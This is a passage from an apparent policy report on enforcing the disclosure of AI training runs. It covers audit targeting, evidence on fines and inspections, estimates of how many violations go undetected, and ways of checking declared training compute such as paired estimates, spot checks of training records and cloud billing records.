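Greenberg's third group strengthens the threat. A watched firm that offends again goes into a group with no exit, and fear of losing its chance of release keeps it compliant. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, point out that this scheme fails if audits sometimes find violations that didn't happen. Every firm then eventually ends up in the last group, where the regulator has to inspect it in every period. The regulator in the example, with only two audits a year, could not do this once a third firm entered the group.

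Harrington's result also depends on firms caring about the future. If the firms valued next year's dollar at 80 cents instead of 90, the largest gain the penalties could deter would fall to about $33 million, and the watched firms would violate. A company that expects to train only one enormous model has nothing to gain from trusted status afterwards, so only the $20 million expected fine deters it.

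Audits that miss violations weaken deterrence more than one might expect. Suppose, as earlier in this report, that an audit of a guilty developer leads to a penalty only one time in five. If the regulator releases every watched firm unless it establishes a violation, a guilty firm is nearly as likely to be released as an innocent one. At the same audit rates as before, the largest gain the regulator can deter falls by almost 90 per cent, from $42.5 million to about $4.6 million. Friesen notes that the results hold under imperfect inspections as long as these can distinguish guilty firms from innocent ones to some extent. The direction of the effect does hold here, but the effect is much smaller.

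These models also assume that the regulator knows what compliance costs each firm. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and their costs are known, and need not hold otherwise. In the example, a regulator that believed the gain was $40 million when it was really $50 million would watch eight firms and deter none of them.

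Cason and Gangadharan tested the basic mechanism on 114 students at Purdue University. The students chose whether to comply, and the software inspected them with a probability of 20 per cent in the good group and 50 per cent in the bad one. The fine was 50 experimental dollars in the good group and 300 in the bad one. In one treatment, compliance cost 200, which was more than the expected fine of 150 in the bad group, but a student who passed an inspection there had a 90 per cent chance of release to the good group. The theory predicts that everyone will violate in the good group and comply in the bad one. The actual compliance rates were 11 per cent in the good group and 63 per cent in the bad one, so the prospect of release clearly mattered, but less than predicted. Across the treatments, violations rose when compliance cost more and when release was less likely, but without the sharp jumps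 that the theory predicts.

They also describe an experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993) in which participants caught cheating were certain to be audited, either on earlier rounds or on the next two. Compliance was lower with the future audits, because participants could cheat until caught and then report honestly for two rounds. A regulator that can still obtain old records should therefore audit earlier periods after it finds a violation.

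Even if grouping can work, it may not explain the American puzzle. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest that the regulator overlooks violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. In an example from Heyes's survey, a firm would have to spend 15 to comply with each of two rules, and the maximum penalty for breaking either is 10, so it would break both even if punishment were certain. But if the regulator offers to ignore one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm spends 15 to avoid penalties of 20. Part of the puzzle may also have come from how agencies recorded compliance. Heyes warns that they almost always classify a firm as compliant until they show otherwise, and cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office that only 3 per cent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

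### Letting the report decide

Where firms have to file reports, the regulator can use them to decide whom to audit, and they are more recent than the firms' records. The classic papers are again about tax. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) consider an authority that can't see how rich people are and has to pay for each audit. It does best to audit people less often the more wealth they report. Poor people gain nothing by pretending to be rich, so auditing the highest reports would catch no one.

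Suppose five of the twenty firms have trained a model above a compute threshold and fifteen have not. A firm above the threshold saves $40 million by reporting that it is below. The regulator can skip firms that report large runs and audit only the others. If all firms are honest, there are fifteen low reports, so two audits a year give each a 13.3 per cent chance of an audit. A fine just over $300 million is enough to keep the five honest, compared with just over $400 million if the regulator drew from all twenty firms. Unlike Harrington's scheme, this one is designed for full compliance.

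When firms' duties increase with the compute they report, the regulator should set the audit rate for each tier in proportion to what a firm could save by falsely reporting that it belongs there. Suppose a false report could save a firm $40 million in the lowest tier and $15 million in the middle tier. If the fine is $300 million, the regulator should audit just over 13.3 per cent of reports in the lowest tier, just over 5 per cent in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Top-tier firms may still need checks on their safety work, but not on whether they have understated their compute.

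The choice among low reports should stay random. If the regulator audited them in alphabetical order, firms near the end of the alphabet could lie without risk. If it audited every report below some figure, firms would learn to report slightly more. Random selection also lets the same number of audits deter more firms. Two audits that firms can predict deter only the two firms concerned, while a 13.3 per cent risk of audit, backed by a sufficient fine, deters all five that have something to hide. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) finds that random audits are best even when taxpayers dislike risk, and that the authority should reward those whom an audit proves honest.

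The regulator has to commit to these audits before the reports arrive. If the scheme works, every low report is true, so a regulator that could skip the audits would skip them, and the two sides would be back in the inspection game.

The same audit policy can lead to either widespread honesty or widespread lying, a problem that older models mostly assume away. The preprint *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) therefore judges each policy by the worst outcome it allows. It studies people who overstate their claims to benefits or credit, so audits target high reports. The same logic applies to firms that underreport their training runs, except that audits would target low reports.

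Suppose the fine in the example is $320 million. If the five large developers are honest, one that considers lying expects to lose about $40 million or slightly more, depending on whether it counts its own false report among the low ones. That is just enough to keep it honest. But if all five lie, there are twenty low reports and the audit rate falls to 10 per cent. The expected fine is then $32 million, and lying pays, because each false report lowers the chance that the others are audited. Das and colleagues derive the audit budget at or below which universal lying can sustain itself. It equals the gap between the largest reward that a report can bring and the next largest, divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the largest, times the number of firms. With only two possible reports, as here, the gap is the whole $40 million, so the threshold is 20 × 40/320, or 2.5 audits. Three audits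 would rule out universal lying, although two are enough when firms are honest. A regulator should therefore budget for more audits than it expects to need.

They prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the regulator or society as a whole worse off, provided that the regulator adjusts its policy. The penalty result extends Becker's trade-off between fines and audits to firms that choose what to report. It assumes that audits never accuse an honest person and that courts impose whatever penalty the rules prescribe, so the earlier objections to enormous fines still stand. They also show that, if penalties don't rise proportionally faster than the rewards for lying, a regulator that pays for each audit gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of reports before it sets its audit rates, so it can publish them in advance.

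### Targeting in the United States and Gujarat

The EPA has run something like Harrington's scheme on a large scale. Under the Clean Air Act, it and the states classify each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a high-priority violator. In an example from Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's working paper, a Texas oil refinery became a high-priority violator in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The next year, regulators fined it twice the usual amount for a smaller release similar to ones before the leak. The refinery left the category in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control.

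The working paper covers 107,705 plants in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. Scrutiny rises steeply with status:

| Status of plant | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

These averages can't show whether escalation works, because worse plants would attract more inspections and fines under any system. The economists therefore used the timing of plants' investments to estimate what fines, inspections, status and new equipment cost the plants, and then simulated other penalty rules. The published version, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), finds that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher for the same total in fines. To hold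 damage constant under that system, fines would have to rise by 519 per cent, to more than six times their level.

That strongly supports treating repeat offenders more harshly, though the evidence comes from a model and not an experiment. The simulations also change how fines escalate much more than they change which plants the agency inspects. The working paper finds little benefit in making fines escalate more steeply. It estimates that high-priority status, apart from the accompanying fines and inspections, is as bad for a plant as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, perhaps because it damages the plant's reputation. If so, the status is bad even for a plant that has started to obey, and the threat of it deters more than it does in Friesen's model.

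In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and colleagues report an experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen set of plants and required that the extra inspections be random too. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because many of the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. They found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator assigned at its own discretion.

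To separate the effect of the number of inspections from that of the choice of plants, they fitted a model to the results. It implies that the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. The inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though its information about the plants was poor. This suggests that local knowledge can help a lot compared with choosing plants at random. The threefold figure again comes from simulation and applies to only one agency. Inspectors elsewhere could use the same freedom to spare their friends.

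A small experiment with random audits can thus make auditing look less effective than it is. A regulator with some idea of who is cheating should usually act on it, but it has good reason to keep a few audits random. If it audits only the firms it suspects, it will never learn about other violators, and its records will seem to confirm its suspicions.

### Violators who are not on the list

Both agencies knew where the plants were. The EPA treats building a major source of pollution without the required permit as a high-priority violation, but even an unpermitted plant is visible and has a fixed location. Every scheme in this section also starts with a list of twenty firms. Harrington's regulator has no record of a firm's compliance until it has audited that firm at least once, and the tax models assume that everyone files a return.

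A firm missing from the list is never audited, however the regulator divides its audits among the listed firms. Suppose that the twenty listed firms are all honest, but that any of 180 other companies could have trained a large model without telling anyone. If the regulator uses one of its two audits on a company picked at random from the 180, each has a 1 in 180 chance of being audited, or about 0.6 per cent. Deterring a $40 million gain would then take a fine of more than $7.2 billion, even if the audit never missed a hidden run. If the regulator uses both audits on unlisted companies, the fine still has to exceed $3.6 billion, and none of the listed firms is audited.

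Heavier scrutiny of listed firms can give other firms more reason to stay off the list. A company about to cross the threshold weighs the audits it would face if it came forward against the small risk of discovery if it didn't. The regulator can reduce the temptation to stay silent by treating silence as the lowest possible report, and therefore the most suspicious, but only if it can tell which silent companies were capable of a large run. New York's registration duty will help by giving the state a list of large frontier developers, but the list won't show which of them have undisclosed runs, and it will omit any developer that should have registered but didn't. To find either group, the regulator needs information that doesn't depend on the developer, such as records of who bought or rented the chips.

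## What does the evidence show about fines, inspections and compliance?

In Becker's model, a firm that cares only about the expected penalty responds as strongly to a 10 per cent rise in the fine as to a 10 per cent rise in the chance of paying it, but real offenders may not. Most research on this question is about individuals, such as burglars and drivers. A few good studies cover factories and workplaces, and a smaller literature estimates how many violations go undetected.

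### Certainty and severity

*Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review of crime research for economists, reports that studies consistently find that police presence deters crime, whether a city hires more officers or redeploys the ones it has. Studies of lengthening already long prison terms find a modest effect at most. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) likewise found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a more recent review, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

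These studies give regulators little reason to abandon fines and hire inspectors instead, because the severity they measure is mostly years in prison. Extra years at the end of a long sentence are a weak threat because offenders discount the distant future. If an offender discounts it at 10 per cent a year, lengthening a sentence from 20 to 25 years raises its burden, as the offender sees it today, by less than 7 per cent, even though the sentence is 25 per cent longer. Doubling a fine, by contrast, doubles what the firm pays. Police officers also differ from auditors, because an officer on the corner may prevent a burglary by standing there, whereas an auditor usually arrives after the violation.

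Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, gives one explanation for the greater effect of certainty, which is that offenders may suffer informal consequences such as censure once they are caught, whatever the sentence. This may also apply to companies. A developer caught hiding a run could lose customers and staff even if the fine were small.

The finding that certainty of punishment deters more than severity is much less secure for regulated firms. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, reports that several earlier papers had estimated the two effects on firms separately, but none had formally compared them. It also notes that in laboratory experiments, unlike in the crime studies, severity deters more than certainty. This may be partly because experimenters usually tell participants the odds of punishment, while burglars and polluters have to guess them.

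### Red lights and paper mills

When the penalty is a fine, its size seems to matter a good deal. *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2004) reports that drivers in Israel and San Francisco ran far fewer red lights after the fine went up. Young drivers and those with older cars responded most, perhaps because they had less money. People with convictions for violent or property offences ran more red lights than others, but responded to the higher fine just as strongly. An early draft, *The Response to Large and Small Penalties*, stresses that the penalties changed for reasons outside the drivers' control, which makes it more likely that the higher fine caused the drop. The draft also contrasts this result with older studies in which criminals barely responded to longer prison terms.

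Paper mills are a closer comparison to AI developers than drivers are. Drivers decide in a second or two and pay their own fines, while a company's managers can take months to decide and its shareholders pay. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges into rivers every month. The data show 423 violations and only 24 fines, or about one fine for every 18 violations. The fines averaged $48,000, which works out to about $2,700 per violation.

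Yet these few fines had a large effect. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of the drop came from what Shimshack and Ward call regulator reputation. Mills saw that the regulator was willing to fine someone, and this alone reduced violations by an estimated 64 per cent. Including the fined mill's extra response raised the estimate only to 67 per cent, and the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the second year, the reputation effect had shrunk to 27 per cent. Formal orders, notices and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. An extra inspection also reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine.

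The mills' own reports had already covered the first steps of detection, so a mill knew that the regulator could see its violation. It was unsure whether the regulator would punish it, and a fine on a neighbour was good evidence that the regulator might.

The study provides less evidence on whether larger fines deter more. It estimates that a 1 per cent increase in the total fined reduces the chance of a violation by 0.11 per cent. But it measures fines on a logarithmic scale, where the step from no fine to $48,000 is about sixteen times as large as the step from $48,000 to $96,000, so the estimate mostly reflects the difference between imposing a fine and imposing none.

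Regulators also tend to impose fines after periods of poor compliance, so violations might have fallen even without the fines. This probably explains little of the result, because those periods ended within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. A more serious concern is that mills reported their own violations, and fear of fines might have led some to falsify their reports. Shimshack and Ward compared reports from months with and without an inspector present and found no significant difference. They acknowledge that a mill filing false reports could have passed this test by cutting its discharges while the inspector was there, and inspectors had to discuss each visit with management beforehand.

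A second paper by Shimshack and Ward, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, finds that many plants already below their legal limits reduced their discharges further when regulators fined other plants. However, *Enforcement Leakage* (2017) warns that the effect on other plants can be negative. For example, a regulator busy with one plant may have less time to watch the others.

### A fine that made things worse

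The fines that Shimshack and Ward studied worked even though they were small compared with the cost of running a mill. In a much-cited experiment in Israel, a small fine for collecting children late from day care made parents late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to wait when parents were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

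| Average number of late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the wait into a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels. Either would explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

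The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks that Econlib quoted in 2005, he said that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment, recorded each family's lateness and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness rose again when the fine began and did not fall when it ended. It increased most among families who were often late at the start.

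Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance for a task and varied what they owed if they didn't do it. Average performance was the same whether they owed nothing, a small amount or an amount proportional to the extra work their failure caused a partner. But people who cared about others worked less when they could pay instead, while selfish people worked more. When the money went to the experimenter rather than the partner, so that it looked like a penalty and not a purchase, the people who cared about others complied more.

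A regulator's fine goes to the state, which should make it look more like a penalty than the fine for late pickup in Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care study. The parents in that study also had nothing to hide, since a teacher was always there to see them arrive. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a very large fine would probably have kept everyone on time. One of their explanations, that the fine showed parents how limited the consequences of lateness were, is still relevant to a developer. If managers are unsure how badly a government would react to a hidden run, a published maximum penalty of $1 million may reassure them.

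### Inspections, random and scheduled

Regulators usually inspect the worst firms, so comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones tends to make inspections look useless or even harmful. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) avoided this problem by using data from California, where the safety regulator had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs (Levine 2012, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives). The study found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

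The 9 per cent fall is not directly comparable with the two-thirds fall at the paper mills, because the studies measure different things. All 818 Californian workplaces faced the same threat of inspection, so if that threat made them all safer, comparing the two groups would not show it. The experiment measures the added effect of a visit, which includes the inspector's advice, such as pointing out a broken guard rail, as well as fear of the next fine.

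Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later found a similar effect in a federal programme that directed inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate (Arnold Ventures, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*). They estimated that each randomly assigned inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of about 9 per cent. The regulator could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most, which fits the results from Gujarat.

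Inspections are much less effective if firms know when to expect them. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors measured air quality only once every six days, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from brief reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked exceeding federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions.

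Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute* quotes a press account that put the average gap at 1.6 per cent, with larger gaps in some areas with a lot of mining or with paper and lumber mills. The average is small, but it matters mainly because the official monitors could never have revealed it.

Local officials sometimes control the monitors as well. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors tended to stop recording on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the United States, they found clusters of monitors that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. A developer that measures its own training compute has the same opportunity to leave gaps in its records.

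### Counting violations that nobody found

Economists have tried four main ways of estimating how many violations regulators miss, and hence p.

The most direct way to estimate how many violations go undetected is to audit a random sample and scale up the results, as the US Internal Revenue Service does with tax returns. The estimate includes only violations that an audit can find. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) concluded that random audits missed much of the income that the richest Americans hid in offshore accounts and private businesses. Random audits are most likely to miss the most sophisticated offenders, who matter most in the case of training runs.

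Another method starts with how long offenders lasted before somebody caught them. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, applied it to cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Let λ be the rate per year at which the authorities catch a cartel. If the rate is constant and capture is what ends a cartel, the average cartel lasts 1/λ years, and its chance of capture in any one year is

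1 − e^(−λ).

An average life of six years gives a λ of 1/6 and a yearly chance of detection of about 15 per cent. Bryant and Eckard studied 184 American cartel cases between 1961 and 1988 and estimated that this chance was at most 13 to 17 per cent. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applies a similar method to European cases and estimates about 13 per cent.

These figures rest on the strong assumptions that new cartels form at a steady rate and that the authorities catch them at a steady rate. Extending the figures from the cartels that were caught to all cartels is the most doubtful step. Suppose half of all cartels face a 15 per cent chance of capture each year and the other half are never caught. The court records will contain only the first half, so the method will return 15 per cent, which is too high for cartels as a whole. The estimate is therefore best read as a ceiling.

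The 15 per cent figure is the chance of being caught in a given year, but people also quote it as the chance of ever being caught. A cartel that faces that risk every year has a 56 per cent chance of being caught within five years. If the invented developer faced a 15 per cent yearly risk of a penalty for its hidden run during the three years its records survived, its total p would be 39 per cent. Ignoring discounting, a fine of about $104 million would remove its gain. A regulator that mistook the yearly figure for the total would think it needed a fine of $267 million.

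Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg*, borrowed a third method from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches 100, marks them and puts them back. If a later catch of 50 includes 10 marked fish, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, which would then be about 500. Ormosi applied this method to firms that the European Commission had caught in cartels, treating repeat offenders as marked fish caught again, and estimated that the Commission discovered less than a fifth of cartelising firms. The simplest form of the method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. If some always escape the net, the population is larger than estimated and the true capture rate is lower. Ormosi's version allows for some differences between firms, but no version can provide much information about firms that were never at risk of being caught.

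The fourth method relies on a chance event that brings some companies under closer scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024), in *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?*, used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and these auditors, investors and journalists examined them unusually closely. Frauds that had begun earlier came to light more often at these companies than at others. If the closer scrutiny had exposed every fraud, p would equal the normal rate of exposure divided by the rate among Andersen's former clients. On that assumption, about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The true share is probably lower, because even close scrutiny misses some frauds.

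Price-fixing and accounting fraud leave victims or investors with a reason to complain, which helps the authorities detect them. Hidden training runs may leave nobody with such a reason, so the estimates give a regulator little cause for optimism. Two of the methods also require data on past offenders, so they can't estimate p for hidden runs until regulators have caught many of them. Zou had better data from satellites, which the polluters did not control and which covered days without scheduled monitoring.

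### Fines based on revenue

The closest existing parallel to the AI Act's penalties comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Like the AI Act, it ties the largest fines to a company's size, with a maximum of 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, 4 per cent is $800 million, which equals its break-even fine when p is 5 per cent.

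The maximum fine is a poor guide to what a company will probably pay. In May 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States. This was the largest GDPR fine at the time, but it was only about 1.1 per cent of Meta's revenue in the previous year. The same share of the invented developer's revenue would be about $220 million. With p at 5 per cent, the developer's expected fine would be $11 million, compared with a gain of $40 million.

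Fines of any size are unusual. The privacy group noyb (2025) calculated from official statistics that only 1.3 per cent of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Noyb brings such cases and so has an interest in the result, and many complaints were no doubt too trivial to deserve a fine. But a company that knew the figure would still have reason to discount the maximum fine heavily.

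*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies they used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, many of which collect personal data. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites' use of these companies for European visitors fell by 15 per cent. By the end of 2018 the overall decline had disappeared, although it persisted for advertising companies, which regulators scrutinised most. Websites may have expected strict enforcement, seen little of it and resumed using these companies except where regulators were still looking. Other things also changed in those months, so this evidence is only suggestive.

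A second study shows that a high maximum fine can achieve little even when anyone can see the violations. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 consent pop-ups on popular British websites and judged that 11.8 per cent met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse tracking as to accept it. A site that broke the rules in principle risked a fine of €20 million or more, but regulators did not have the staff to pursue hundreds of sites.

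None of this evidence isolates the effect of basing fines on revenue. The GDPR changed firms' duties, the maximum fines and regulators' powers across the EU on the same day, so there is no comparison group of similar firms with the same duties but lower maximum fines. The evidence does suggest that a high maximum has little effect when firms expect regulators not to use it.

### From thousands of firms to twenty

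The effect of a fine on other firms should carry over well to AI developers. If twenty companies have a duty to disclose, all of them will hear about the first fine the same day, and their lawyers will read the decision. But the effect would be hard to sustain. At the paper mills, it fell by more than half in the second year. A regulator with only twenty firms to watch might find one violation in five years, and by then its reputation would have faded. Published annual audits could remind developers that the regulator was still checking, but the mills were fined as well as inspected, and Shimshack and Ward found that an additional inspection had far less effect than a fine.

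Even that result is weak evidence about the effect of a first inspection. The law required regulators to inspect each large mill at least once a year, so the study measured the effect of slightly more frequent inspections. If a regulator has never inspected a developer's computing records, the effect of a first audit could be much larger, or much smaller if the auditors don't know what to look for. The Californian experiment is more relevant because it compared workplaces that were inspected with ones that were not. But a safety inspector can see most hazards by walking around a building, and a training run is much easier to hide.

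The comparison with mills is also weaker for undeclared runs because the mills reported their own violations every month and feared criminal penalties, including prison, for lying. When a mill was fined for a discharge it had reported, other mills learned that reported discharges could be expensive. If a regulator fines a developer for a run it discovered, other developers learn that the regulator can discover runs, but they also learn how it found this one and may avoid the same mistake. Fining a developer for a late notice it sent voluntarily would be worse, because other developers would learn that a company can be punished for coming forward.

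The economic models fit large companies better than they fit burglars, because large companies employ people to estimate risks and can pay for advice before they act. But a few executives racing to finish an AI model may not weigh the risks calmly. The crime and pollution studies can't show which description is right for frontier AI.

A regulator will struggle to learn from its own experience whether fines and inspections improve compliance. Suppose that two of its twenty developers would hide a run under the current rules and that a new policy cuts this to one. The regulator couldn't distinguish a change of one company from chance, and it would see the change only if it knew about the hidden runs. It could learn more from the developers that do report, by checking their stated compute against electricity bills or cloud invoices each year and seeing whether the errors shrink after an audit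 or a fine.

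## How likely is a regulator to discover an undisclosed training run?

No published study has measured how often regulators would discover a hidden training run. Researchers have worked out how a regulator could look for hidden runs and what would defeat each method. Their results show which violations a regulator could expect to find and which it would probably miss, but they don't give a value for p.

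A regulator can check a declaration that understates compute, but how easily it can find an undeclared run depends on where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes undeclared work at data centres known to the authorities from work at data centres they have never found.

### Two estimates of one run

A developer can calculate training compute from its hardware or from its model. The hardware-based estimate is

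number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The parameter-based estimate is

6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the small pieces of text it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change.

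Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the first formula would give the same total after about 67 days. A developer that wanted to halve its declared compute would have to falsify inputs to both formulas so that the results agreed.

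Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates. The European Commission could add a third, based on the electricity the run used, and the AI Act already lets it demand the documents behind these estimates. Comparing the estimates is probably the cheapest check available, but it is weak against deliberate fraud because every input comes from the developer, and false estimates will pass if they match.

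### How much error to allow

Honest estimates from the two methods can also differ by up to a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues, who call a gap implausible only when it exceeds a factor of about ten. One cause is utilisation, which is typically between 20 and 60 per cent in language-model training, so an auditor who has to guess it could be wrong by a factor of three. The auditor also needs to know which number format the developer used, because chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

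Lawyers can also argue about which activities count toward a model's compute. The AI Act's recitals include generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces, but Erben and colleagues would normally exclude it.

Near a threshold, errors of this size determine whether the duty applies. Suppose a developer's two honest estimates are 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25. Their ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. Their harmonic mean, which Erben and colleagues recommend, gives more weight to the lower estimate and is 0.93 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. A regulator shouldn't try to prove a violation from such estimates, and would be unlikely to succeed.

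The same tolerance protects dishonest developers whose compute use is well above the threshold. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations and falsified one estimate as 0.95 × 10^25, its two estimates would differ by a factor of about 9.5. That should make any regulator suspicious, but it is still below the level that Erben and colleagues call implausible.

A stricter cut-off catches more developers that understate their compute, but it also flags more honest ones. Suppose two of twenty developers understate their compute, and a cut-off flags 60 per cent of those who understate and 5 per cent of those who don't. On average, it flags 1.2 guilty developers and 0.9 innocent ones, so more than two in five of those flagged are innocent. Fining developers on this evidence alone would also weaken deterrence, as wrongful penalties generally do. The gap works much better as a reason to audit. Auditors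 would then visit about two developers instead of twenty, and an innocent firm would lose some staff time instead of a large sum of money.

### Spot checks on training records

Once the auditors have the records, they can rerun parts of the training. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents such a check for a client that pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company records every training step and seals the records with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that any later change can be detected. The auditor then picks steps at random, reruns them and compares the results with the records. The steps must be picked after the records are sealed, because a company that knew which steps would be checked could falsify the others.

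If k of N records are false and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … ], with s terms in the product.

Xia and colleagues calculate that if one of 200 records is false, checking 10 of them finds it 5 per cent of the time. The chance of finding at least one false record rises to 23 per cent if five are false and 41 per cent if ten are. They also calculate how many checks would raise the chance to 90 per cent. The table also gives the chance for twenty false records and the fine that would deter a $40 million violation. The fine assumes that the developer also forfeits the gain and always pays when the auditor finds a false record.

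| False records out of 200 | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance | Fine needed on top of forfeiture, with 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 | $760 million |
| 5 | 23% | 74 | $135 million |
| 10 | 41% | 41 | $58 million |
| 20 | 66% | 21 | $21 million |

Spot checks are good at finding widespread falsification but poor at finding a single false entry, which makes them fairly well suited to verifying training compute. A developer that falsified half of its 200 records would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten checks.

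Xia and colleagues also tried directing more of the checks to steps that looked unusual. For the same chance of selecting a false step, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent compared with purely random checks when the violation was an altered training setting. When the violation was skipped work that left no unusual trace, the audit took 38 per cent longer. The company under audit supplies the signals that make a step look unusual and may be able to disguise them, which is another reason to keep some audits random.

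Sampling can expose false records but not missing ones, which is the larger limitation. A developer that trains a second model and gives the auditor no records of it will pass every check. The auditor also needs access to the model and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The experiments involved fine-tuning fairly small models, and rerunning even part of a frontier run would take far more hardware.

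Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, and suggest that regulators accept average figures instead of a log from each chip. Averages are easier to submit, but they give an auditor no individual logs to sample. The regulator could accept averages with the declaration and require the developer to keep the detailed logs for an audit.

### Records that the developer did not write

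Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Many also collect data on network traffic and energy use. A regulator with these records could check a customer's declaration against them, and could find customers that declared nothing but had access to enough chips for a large run.

The records mainly establish an upper limit on how much compute a customer could have used for training. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days, at 40 per cent utilisation, can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to train a model above the EU threshold, but the customer could instead have spent most of it on small experiments and on answering users' questions. More detailed data on how the chips communicated would help to distinguish these uses.

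Identifying large customers, much as banks identify account holders, gives the regulator a list of names to compare with the notifications it has received. The list includes companies the regulator had never thought of as AI developers, but it can't show what any customer did with the chips.

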